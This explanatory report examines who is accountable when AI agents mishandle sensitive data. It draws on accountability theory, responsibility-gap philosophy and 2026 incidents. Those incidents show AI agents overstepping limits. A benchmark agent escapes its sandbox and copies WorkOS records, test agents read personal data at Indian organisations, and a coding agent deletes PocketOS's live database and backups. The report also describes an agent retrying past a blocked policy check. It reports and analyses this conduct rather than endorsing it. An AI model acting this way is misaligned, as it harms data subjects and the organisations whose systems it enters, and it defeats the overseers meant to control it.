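# Who answers when an AI agent mishandles sensitive data

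## The people and companies behind an AI agent, and what accountability asks of them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using other programs and data. Whereas a chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer without a person deciding each step. Companies and public bodies now use agents on personal and confidential records, and agents sometimes disclose, alter or delete data that they should have protected. Several companies and people are usually involved when this happens, and it is often unclear which of them must explain it, correct it and pay for the harm. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named "accountability gaps" among the new risks when it announced joint guidance on agents in May.

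### How an agent acts

Definitions of an agent vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identifies some common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The model that does the planning is usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around the model gives it written instructions, stores a memory of earlier work and connects it to tools such as a database, an email account or a web browser.

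A model cannot open a database on its own. It acts through tool calls, each a single request by the agent to another program. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks the exchange into steps. The agent software sends the model a task description and a list of available tools. The model returns text and a tool instruction, such as to search the customer table for a name. The agent software approves the instruction and passes it to the tool, which is often an independent service with its own access rules. The result changes what the agent has to work with, and the cycle repeats.

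In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. Each step is routine office work. A day later, the recipient points out that the email contained details the company should have withheld. Nian and colleagues ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

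### Permissions and credentials

The agent needs permission to read customer records, and it proves it has permission by presenting a credential, typically a secret key or a token, to the database or mail server. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's behalf within set limits. The Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools, also relies on OAuth.

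How best to apply such standards to agents is not yet settled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public several basic questions, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still lists it as soliciting comments.

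Organisations tend to give agents too much access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate guidance that CISA announced, comes from six cyber security agencies in five countries. Its examples of excessive access include a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some businesses already use them for sensitive work. IMDA describes a private bank whose agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth from tax submissions and property documents, and human reviewers approve the result.

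An agent can also acquire access that nobody meant to give it. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and report that agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. In one healthcare practitioner's example, an employee with clearance to see patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no clearance. The colleague can then get the records by asking the agent, without any attack or malfunction. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, and both authors work for Credo AI, which has a commercial interest in AI governance.

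### Sensitive data and its mishandling

Sensitive data is personal, confidential or secret information that can harm someone if it is exposed, altered or lost. Examples include health records, trade secrets, and passwords and access keys, which can be used to reach more data. An agent mishandles such data when it reads, discloses, changes, keeps or deletes it without authority or against a rule.

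An agent's authority to disclose data is narrower than its access to that data. The agent in the email case had working credentials for the customer records and the mail server, and using both was part of its job, but it had no authority to send that information to that recipient. IMDA notes that an agent can disclose data this way without any intruder, because it does not recognise the data as sensitive.

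An agent can also mishandle data without leaking it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant disclosed no secrets, but it also removed another customer from a waiting list without authority and could not reverse the change.

### Who stands behind the agent

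Six parties matter in the email case, counting the person whom the leaked information is about.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: the company that trains the AI model | The model's training and general behaviour | The model's known weaknesses; the text going in and out, if it also hosts the model |
| Agent builder: the company or person that adds instructions, tools and permissions | The agent's design and default limits | How the parts fit together, and what testing revealed |
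| Deployer: the organisation that puts the agent to work on its own tasks and data | Which tasks and records the agent gets, and which actions need approval | Its own policies, its customers and the likely harm |
| User: the person who gives the task | The request, and any approval the agent asks for | The request and whatever the agent displays |
| Host of the data or tool: the company running the database, mail server or outside service | Access rules, and what the service returns | The requests that arrive, and the identity attached to them |
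| Data subject: the person whom the data is about | Usually nothing | Often only the harm, afterwards |

One company can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. The terms also vary by author. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer of an AI system, and some lawyers say "deployer" where the table says "agent builder".

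In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the lawyers Reed, Austria and colleagues describe how knowledge and control are divided among the organisations in the supply chain. Developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them. Builders adapt a model to the setting where harm occurs, although they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The organisation using the agent understands its own work best but may never hear of a failure that a developer or builder has already seen. Commercial secrecy explains part of this, but some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so no single supplier had anything to disclose.

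This is legal analysis rather than measurement, but technical work describes the same division. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) models an agent whose components come from a cloud host, a model provider, tool providers and an application owner, and observes that a single party rarely controls them all. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) assumes that the model's vendor logs the model but can't see the agent's software and tools, which run on the operator's machines. It argues that this assumption holds broadly in practice. In the email case, the developer might therefore have a copy of the draft without knowing that company policy forbade sending it, while the company, which knows the policy, may have no copy of what passed between the agent and the model.

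The developer may still be able to help protect sensitive data. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accepts that a developer cannot foresee risks that depend on a later agent's tools and surroundings. But it adds that some protections, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably when built into the model than when added to each agent separately.

### What accountability consists of

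Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain an act to someone entitled to judge it, and to bear the consequences. The definition comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum", such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026) applies the idea to applications of language models and adds the standards against which the forum judges. According to *LAAF*, there is no accountability if any of these elements is missing.

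In the email case, the deployer is the obvious actor. It may owe an account to a regulator, its own board and the data subject. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) supports including the data subject, since it holds that suffering harm from blameworthy action is almost always enough to entitle a person to demand an explanation. The account has to cover both the email and the earlier decisions that made it possible, such as connecting the agent to the full customer table. Consequences range from a fine or compensation to bad publicity. Each forum will want different information and apply its own standard, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

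Bovens insists that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information. A company that publishes its agent's logs is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone can question it about them and act on the answers. Restricting an agent's permissions beforehand is control rather than accountability, because accountability looks back at what the agent did.

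The agent cannot take the actor's place. Kun (2025) observes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that in too many cases people can neither question nor sanction today's AI. Anyone can ask the agent to explain the email and get a fluent answer, but Reed and colleagues warn that such an explanation has no necessary connection with the truth. That makes the answer weak evidence, and the agent faces no penalty if it is false.

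### Causing, blaming and paying

People often use "responsible" to mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses.

Causal responsibility is the widest kind. A party has it if its conduct was a cause of the outcome, even a minor one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the conduct was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By that test, the employee's request, the builder's instructions, the company's grant of access and the model's output could all be causes of the disclosure. Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that go with a position, such as a manager's duty to review the agent's permissions.

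A party is morally responsible for a harm only if it caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise, and could have foreseen the result. It deserves blame only if it also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. Philosophers dispute whether anyone meets these conditions when a machine that learns does the harm, a problem they call the "responsibility gap". Porter and colleagues rule out blaming the machine, arguing that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise.

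Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. To establish negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. The party that pays may not be the one to blame. Porter and colleagues list causation as a condition of liability, but they also describe vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that an employer can be liable in this way without any causal contribution of its own.

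Accountability does not require any of these findings first. A company can owe its customer an explanation of the email before anyone knows whether the company was negligent, and that explanation often reveals the facts about cause and fault. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and nobody can make any party explain it or bear the consequences.

### How the email case can end without an answer

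Suppose a sales employee built the agent with a no-code tool and has since changed jobs, and the agent kept running without anyone taking it over. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that they fear this in companies that have created thousands of agents, where some may keep working with no clear human owner to switch them off. Having two owners can be as bad as having none. *What's my role?* lists duplicated and uncommunicated responsibilities alongside unassigned ones. For example, the sales and security teams might each believe that the other had checked the outgoing mail. IMDA recommends tying every agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option solves the problem only if the supervising agent itself has a human owner.

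In another version, the company has a named owner, who opens the log and finds that the agent read the records and sent the email. Nian and colleagues note that such a log could omit that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent retried with modified content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, the owner cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent got around a rule, and does not know that someone approved the email and should be answering questions. Even a full log can be misleading. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intruder takes over a minor tool and acts through a trusted purchasing agent, and the records look legitimate because the actions were taken under the agent's identity.

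The company may also already have a policy that makes employees answerable for whatever agents send in their name. The employee then has to explain what happened and bear the consequences, but may have had no say over the agent's access to the records and no chance to read the draft. Porter and colleagues call a person who absorbs the blame for a wider failure a "moral crumple zone", and one who absorbs the legal liability a "liability sink". Their real-world example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber.

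*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* takes the contrary view that the end user bears final responsibility for having used the chain of services in the first place. That is plausible for someone who picks an agent, connects it to a personal mailbox and lets it run, but much less so for an employee who works with whatever the employer installed. Reed and colleagues draw on earlier legal work holding that accountability is coherent only where a party has both knowledge and control. They would keep the organisation using the agent primarily responsible and give its suppliers a share of the responsibility based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

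The deployer cannot retrain the model and may not be able to inspect an agent it bought, but it does decide what the agent can access. If a supplier offers no scoped keys or logs of tool calls, IMDA suggests that the deployer look for another product or restrict the agent's access to sensitive data.

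## How agents have mishandled data, and who took the blame

Unlike the company in the email case, the organisations in several incidents from 2026 had not chosen to use the agents that read their data. Each agent belonged to someone outside the organisation, which had to find out whose it was, if it noticed the intrusion at all.

The same questions apply to every incident: what data the agent reached, what authority it had, who noticed, who was named as responsible, who accepted responsibility, and what happened to those affected. Most of the answers come from companies describing their own failures or their suppliers', so they need to be read with some caution.

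### WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other software companies. Its sales and customer-facing staff used an internal tool that gathered customer records from several systems. On 30 October 2026 an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of those systems, and the company traced the activity to the tool. By then an outsider's AI agent had finished copying records in bulk.

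WorkOS published its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), on 2 November. It told customers that someone had obtained business contact details, account histories, information about how customers used its products, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and chat messages. It said it had found no evidence of access to the production services that customers depend on. WorkOS named no culprit, but reported that the intruder had used an AI-assisted framework that automates breaking into systems. It also discussed "the rise of agentic attacks", with links to three security companies' reports on real intrusions.

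Anyone reading that would have assumed a criminal was responsible, and the trade press did. On 4 November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) listed the company among the victims of hackers. The assumption was reasonable because attackers do use the same framework, as CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) confirms. But they are not its only users, so the tool could not show who was behind the incident.

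The guess proved wrong when a security researcher contacted WorkOS between 3 and 5 November and accepted responsibility. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 6 November, the researcher had been running benchmark tests of an agent's cybersecurity skills when the agent got out of its isolated test environment. Nobody had meant it to access WorkOS. The company asked for proof, and the researcher supplied details of the agent's requests, their timestamps and traces the activity had left. WorkOS's security team and an independent forensics firm found that this material matched the company's logs.

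The match is strong evidence of whose agent it was, but not of what happened to the data afterwards. WorkOS reports that the researcher confirmed deleting all the data and sharing none of it. A company's logs can't verify this because they can show only that records left, so customers are relying on the word of a person whom the company has not named to them.

They are also relying on the researcher having come forward. WorkOS had logs, a security team and hired specialists, but by 2 November it had publicly identified a type of tool but no person. Investigators might eventually have found the researcher, but according to the published account, it was the researcher's own message that identified them. Without it, customers would have had little reason to doubt that a criminal held their contact details. The message came at least nine days after the agent first reached the tool on 25 October,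 and someone watching the test closely could have known sooner.

#### What WorkOS got wrong

WorkOS shared the blame with the researcher, listing four failings of its own. The internal tool was reachable from the internet when it should not have been. It accepted a weak credential intended only for developers' own machines, which the company's controls had failed to keep out of live use. Nothing limited how quickly a visitor could request records. The monitoring missed all of the agent's activity for five days, from its first visit until the employee noticed.

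The tool ran on an older platform. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger default protections, but had not yet moved this one. The company concluded that the missing controls would have reduced or prevented the harm.

Likewise, if the researcher's test environment had contained the agent, it would never have reached WorkOS. Both failures count as causes of the breach under the test that Porter and colleagues propose for causal responsibility, but that does not make the two parties equally to blame. The researcher was running a hacking agent and had a duty to contain it. WorkOS owed its customers a duty to protect the records they had entrusted to it, whoever the intruder was.

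WorkOS began notifying customers on 2 November and warned them that a fraudster could use details from past conversations to make a request look genuine. In its second bulletin, it added that a limited number of the support messages contained email addresses of the customers' own users. Those people are data subjects too, and some of them may never have heard of WorkOS. The company said it appreciated the researcher's cooperation. Its findings do not identify the developer of the model that the agent ran on.

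### The Indian organisations that noticed nothing

WorkOS knew about a breach but not who was responsible. Two weeks earlier, on 15 October 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had issued an advisory about incidents that the affected organisations had not detected at all. The advisory, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, was rated "critical", and its contents reached the public largely through news agencies. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that AI model providers had voluntarily told CERT-In about agents that went beyond their assigned tasks during research and evaluation and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents read business records containing personal data and confidential material. Every case came to light because a provider reviewed its own records and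 reported what it found.

The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, and through cloud accounts that had more access than they needed. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), a digest of reports by TechCrunch and The Hindu, relays TechCrunch's view that the agents appear to have used whatever access was available, with no sign that they exploited software flaws. Having working credentials is not the same as having permission, though, and CERT-In was clear that the agents had exceeded their authority.

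The public can't yet tell who was responsible. CERT-In named neither the providers nor the affected organisations (The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, more than one provider was involved, nobody has published the number of organisations, and CERT-In did not say whether the agents had altered anything. *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*, a blog post relaying an analysis in The Hindu (Deshmukh, 2026), adds that the sectors and dates are also unknown, as is whether anyone told the affected organisations afterwards. The analysis found no public statement from a leading AI developer that mentioned Indian systems.

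So there was some accountability, but it was private. In Bovens's terms, the providers were actors who gave an account of their conduct to a forum, CERT-In. It is unknown whether the agency questioned them further or imposed any consequence. The people whose records the agents read had no way to ask for anything.

This discretion has some merit. The providers came forward voluntarily, and a provider that expects headlines may be slower to do so next time. Publishing the names of organisations whose systems are still open could also invite real attackers. But neither is a reason to withhold the information from the affected organisations, which cannot replace an exposed key or warn their customers if they do not know about the access. According to Deshmukh, agents in at least some of the cases found the same exposed credential again and used it in separate runs, which suggests that nobody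 had fixed the exposure in the meantime.

The Indian cases were part of a wider run of incidents. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that models being tested in 2026 reached other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny quotes TechCrunch's observation that governments now depend on the companies causing such breaches to report them voluntarily.

CERT-In's advisory also covers a separate group of incidents, found through the agency's own searches, in which criminals deliberately used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. As the WorkOS case shows, an organisation could easily confuse the two groups when looking at its own logs. Its response would be quite different, because it can ask a developer for records and for confirmation that the data has been deleted, but can't usefully ask a criminal.

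### PocketOS

The agent's owner was easy to identify in the case of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent that the company itself was using deleted its live database and its attached backups in about nine seconds. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the event the next day on X, under the name lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

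The parties match the roles set out earlier. Anthropic developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor built the coding agent around it. PocketOS was the deployer, and Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. The rental businesses depended on all four companies but had no say in what they did.

6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the agent had been doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test setting separate from the live system. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent then found a Railway access key stored on the user's machine. It used the key to delete the live data. PocketOS had created the key for routine work on internet domains. In his post, as saved by Readwise, Crane writes that the company would never have stored the key if it had known it could delete live data.

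Crane and Railway agree on most of these facts but draw different lessons from them. Crane blamed systemic failures at "two heavily-marketed vendors", Cursor and Railway. He complained that Railway's system carried out an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation, and that it kept the backups in the same place as the data, so both were deleted. The most recent backup that PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old. Abdelwahab points out that the request included a valid key and that Railway's system handled it as it would the same request from a developer or an automated build process.

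The disagreement is about whether a host may treat a valid key as proof that the customer wants the requested action. Hosts have long done so, because automated systems need to act without a person clicking "yes" each time, and the customer decides where its keys are kept. That reasoning was easier to accept when the software holding the key did only what a programmer had written. An agent may pick up a key that nobody gave it and use it for a purpose nobody had in mind. But Crane's point about the key's scope would stand even if no AI had been involved, because a person who stole the key or made a mistake with it could have done the same damage.

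When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, in what he called a written confession and used for his headline. Reed and colleagues warn about such explanations, so the confession is not very useful as evidence. The facts that did help to divide responsibility included where the key was stored, what it permitted and where the backups were.

The disruption at PocketOS lasted about 30 hours. Crane told Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, and Railway later recovered the database, which both sides have confirmed, according to 6abc. The recovery repaired most of the harm but did not settle who was at fault. It depended on Railway being able and willing to help, and perhaps on the attention that Crane's post attracted, which 6abc put at more than 6.8 million views.

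### Sorting the cases by cause

Four causes recur in these incidents, and most of the incidents involve more than one of them.

| Cause | WorkOS | Indian organisations | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permission | An internal tool was open to the internet | Cloud accounts allowed more access than they needed to | A key made for domain work could also delete live data |
| Exposed credentials | A live tool accepted a predictable credential | Organisations left keys and settings where outsiders could find them | The company stored a powerful key on a user's machine |
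| Misjudged task | A benchmark test spread to a real company | Test runs went beyond their assigned tasks | Routine work in a test setting ended in the deletion of live data |
| No detection | The company missed the access for five days | The organisations never detected the access | The company noticed quickly, but the data had already gone |

Whoever held the data or issued the keys was mostly responsible for the first two causes. The New Indian Express reports that CERT-In traced all the agent incidents it had observed to conventional security lapses. But CERT-In also said, in a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes from The Hindu, that AI found these weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than human attackers do. A developer that releases such an agent onto the open internet for a test knows that it will meet many badly protected systems, and can hardly claim to be surprised when the agent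 enters one.

CERT-In evidently thought that both the AI developers and the affected organisations had problems to fix. Deshmukh reports that, alongside its findings about exposed keys, the agency advised AI developers to block outgoing network connections by default in the environments where they test their models. That would have addressed the Indian incidents at their source, regardless of the organisations' own security.

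"Misjudged task" is the least certain of the four labels. It covers a model that misunderstood what it was asked to do, one that understood a limit and ignored it, and one that was never clearly told the limit. A different party would be responsible in each case. The model's developer is chiefly answerable when the model disregards a clear instruction, while the agent's builder or the person who set the task is answerable when the instruction is missing. Published accounts rarely distinguish between these cases. They tend to state that the agent "escaped" or "exceeded" its task, and both The Straits Times and 6abc used "rogue" in their headlines. Such words make the agent sound like the culprit and draw attention away from the people who built the test environment or decided where to keep the key.

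Unlike the other three, detection affects how much harm follows rather than explaining how an agent got in. At WorkOS, an alert on 25 October would have given the company five days to shut down the tool before the bulk copying began. At PocketOS, no alert could have helped, because nobody can react to a deletion within nine seconds. Only narrower permissions, a required confirmation or a separate backup would have helped, and somebody had to arrange those in advance.

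### What a collection of incidents cannot show

These cases show that certain failures are possible and how they happen, but not how often agents mishandle data. Each became public by chance, because an employee noticed odd activity, a researcher acted on conscience, a developer checked its records, or a founder had an audience. Cases without such luck stay out of the public record. The Indian organisations, for example, would have reported no incidents if asked before the providers came forward.

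Calculating how often agents mishandle sensitive data also requires knowing how many agents are handling it at a given time, which nobody knows. Ten incidents would be alarming among a thousand agents but not among a hundred million. A rising count does not show that agents are becoming less safe, because companies may be using more agents or disclosing more incidents, or journalists may have become more interested in them.

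Entries in such a collection can also be wrong. A list compiled from the press on 4 November would have filed WorkOS under criminal attacks. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records "significant data loss", although PocketOS got its data back. The monitor labels the summary as AI-generated, with a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views. Press reports can also confuse the parties. 6abc calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", but they are separate companies, and Crane had complained about both. A tally of suppliers based on that report would attribute the agent to Railway instead of Cursor.

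Incident totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Coding agents have published screenshots from 343 firms, which could be counted as one incident or as 343.

These problems are worse for totals published by companies that sell protection, which have a commercial reason to define an incident broadly. Cyera, a data security vendor, has counted 188 cases. That count is a starting point for finding cases to study, but it can't show how common the problem is unless we know what qualified as a case, how Cyera checked it and how many agents were in use over the same period. The true number could still be far higher, because researchers can't count incidents that nobody noticed. Surveys avoid part of this difficulty by asking organisations directly, but an organisation that has missed an intrusion will sincerely answer that it has had none.

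## Whether an autonomous decision can leave nobody responsible

In most of the recorded incidents, somebody had made a mistake by leaving a key exposed or a test environment open. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone took reasonable care and the agent still did something nobody had asked for or expected. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in such cases. If they are right, a company whose agent leaks a customer's details could sometimes offer "the agent decided it" as a valid excuse.

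### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias began *The responsibility gap* (2004) with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified has control over it and accepts responsibility for the results. A person who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

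Matthias thinks that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. His argument, with one step that he leaves mostly unstated, runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different course.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular acts.
3. The machine itself cannot bear blame.
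4. So there are acts of such machines for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility.

To support the claim about prediction, Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can truthfully reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The delay also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, since a machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors. The manufacturer may know how often such lifts perform badly, but Matthias says this statistical knowledge doesn't help decide who is responsible.

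He also considers software agents, though his example in 2004 was the program a search engine uses to index the web. Such a program acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may learn of a fault only much later. This description still fits agents such as the one that got into WorkOS, whose owner came forward only days afterwards.

Matthias says little about blaming the machine because he is concerned with the people around it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives a reason not to blame it. Blame has a point only if it can affect whoever receives it, and present-day machines feel nothing when punished. Being able to feel would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain but nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase.

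Matthias's machines keep learning while they work, whereas the language model inside an agent usually stays fixed while a customer uses it. This difference weakens the comparison only somewhat, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its internal numbers, and an agent's next step depends on documents and tool results that its makers have never seen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that even systems that do not learn can leave gaps in responsibility.

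Matthias is less convincing when he claims that society cannot do without such machines. He means jobs that no simpler program could do and no person could supervise, such as diagnosing lung cancer where there is no pathologist. In the email case, an employee could have read the message before it went out. Matthias counts cost among the reasons supervision may be impossible, which seems too generous to a company that could afford the check and chose to skip it.

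### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps and think Matthias described only the one that concerns blame. The email that disclosed a customer's details does not create all four.

| Gap | What is missing | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, given what they intended, knew or controlled | Opens only if nobody could have been expected to foresee the disclosure |
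| Moral accountability | A person who can explain to others why something happened | Opens, because the employee cannot say why the agent included those details |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to citizens | Does not open for a private company, but could if the agent worked for a tax office |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Opens if nobody thought it was their job to limit the agent's access |

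The moral accountability gap is the easiest to see. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci compare it to a doctor being unable to tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis. The employee can show the request and the email but cannot explain why the agent wrote what it did. The company can still explain its own decisions, including why the agent had access to those records.

Anyone who connects an agent to a full customer table and a mail server can foresee that details from the table may end up in the wrong message. If nobody thought of limiting the agent's access, that was a failure of active responsibility, and somebody usually deserves blame for such a failure. A culpability gap exists only in the rarer case where everyone did what others could reasonably expect of them.

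### Many hands

An investigation into the email might find that the builder wrote vague instructions, the sales team asked for broad access, the security team assumed someone else was checking outgoing mail, and the employee never looked at the draft. Thompson (1980) described this difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Thompson rejected the usual remedies of blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and willed, and whether that official's excuses were valid.

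The handbook chapter illustrates the problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, and the hard part was working out how much each had contributed.

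Matthias's problem would remain even if investigators knew every fact. If one engineer built and ran the lift alone, with a perfect record of everything it did, that engineer would by his argument still not be responsible for the delay. Better records and clearer roles help with the problem of many hands, but they cannot solve Matthias's problem, because there is no responsible person to find. A company has an interest in passing off unclear roles as a true gap, since unclear roles reflect badly on it and a true gap would excuse everyone.

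Sometimes each person's contribution is so small that it hardly seems to deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow the example of pollution, where it would make little sense to hold individuals legally liable for their share, although others may still criticise them for it. The same could be true of a colleague who once forwarded a request for slightly wider access.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

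The best-known reply to Matthias is that people can deserve blame for switching on a machine they cannot predict. The handbook chapter gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the same point about a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians.

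The driver knows only that a seizure is possible, which is the statistical kind of knowledge that Matthias set aside. He was right that it does not predict what a lift will do on a given afternoon. But the owner can use it to see what is at stake in running the lift, and that is enough to judge the decision to run it. Matthias half concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, though he calls this "a different point". It is hardly different for the person whose details were in the email. She wants to know who exposed her records to the risk, and naming the company that connected the agent answers her question.

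Knowing about a risk does not settle whether someone deserves blame, though. Any company that lets staff see customer records accepts some risk of a leak, and few people would blame it for one that reasonable care could not have prevented. The handbook chapter uses "responsible" to mean only that a person is a fair candidate for blame or punishment, which may turn out not to be due. Whether blame is due therefore depends largely on what counts as reasonable care with an agent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci pointed out in 2021 that it was still debatable whether anyone could set standards of care for AI like those engineers set for bridges.

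### Answering for harm without being at fault

Some authors deny that this gap exists. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees with both the pessimists who would halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because he thinks technology has not opened one. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that AI leaves us with more responsible people than we can handle.

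Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean a duty to answer for one's conduct to the people it harmed. A person has this duty, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to the harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Kiener takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. A driver who dismissed the death as nothing to do with him would disrespect the parents. He owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he took care and that it was not enough. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, but most people would probably share his reaction to a driver who simply walked away.

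Kiener then considers a self-driving car whose software sometimes classifies a brief gap in the fog as a clear road and speeds up. Its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused. He thinks the engineer and the owner must both answer for the crash, along with any testers, regulators and consultants who contributed. By the same reasoning, the agent's builder, the company and the employee would all owe the customer an explanation of the email.

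Kiener recognises that this is difficult in practice, because nobody has the means to question so many people and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Measuring their contributions might help. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), for example, calculates a degree of causal responsibility for each party. But Kiener thinks that a small contributor is still answerable. He suggests that someone in a suitable position can volunteer by declaring themselves responsible, after which others can hold them to it without injustice.

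Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) similarly propose that when healthcare uses opaque AI, the relevant parties should take on some moral responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. A company could do this in advance by promising customers that it will answer for whatever its agents do with their data.

If Matthias is talking about blame, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read him, he and Kiener could both be right, since several people may owe an explanation even when none of them deserves blame. Kiener also argues that once people reliably answer for harm, blame is needed only if their answers reveal a fault. This seems too optimistic. Accountability includes consequences as well as explanations, and a company that only has to apologise has little reason to change how it runs its agents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise warn that people who can regularly avoid blame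 will have less incentive to prevent harm.

### When an agent leaves its task

The replies are easiest to accept when an agent does its assigned job badly. They are harder to accept when an agent acts outside its task, because most of them depend on what people could have expected. The handbook chapter concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable. Kiener's obligation to guard against harm covers risks "normally associated with an activity", so it is also weaker in those cases.

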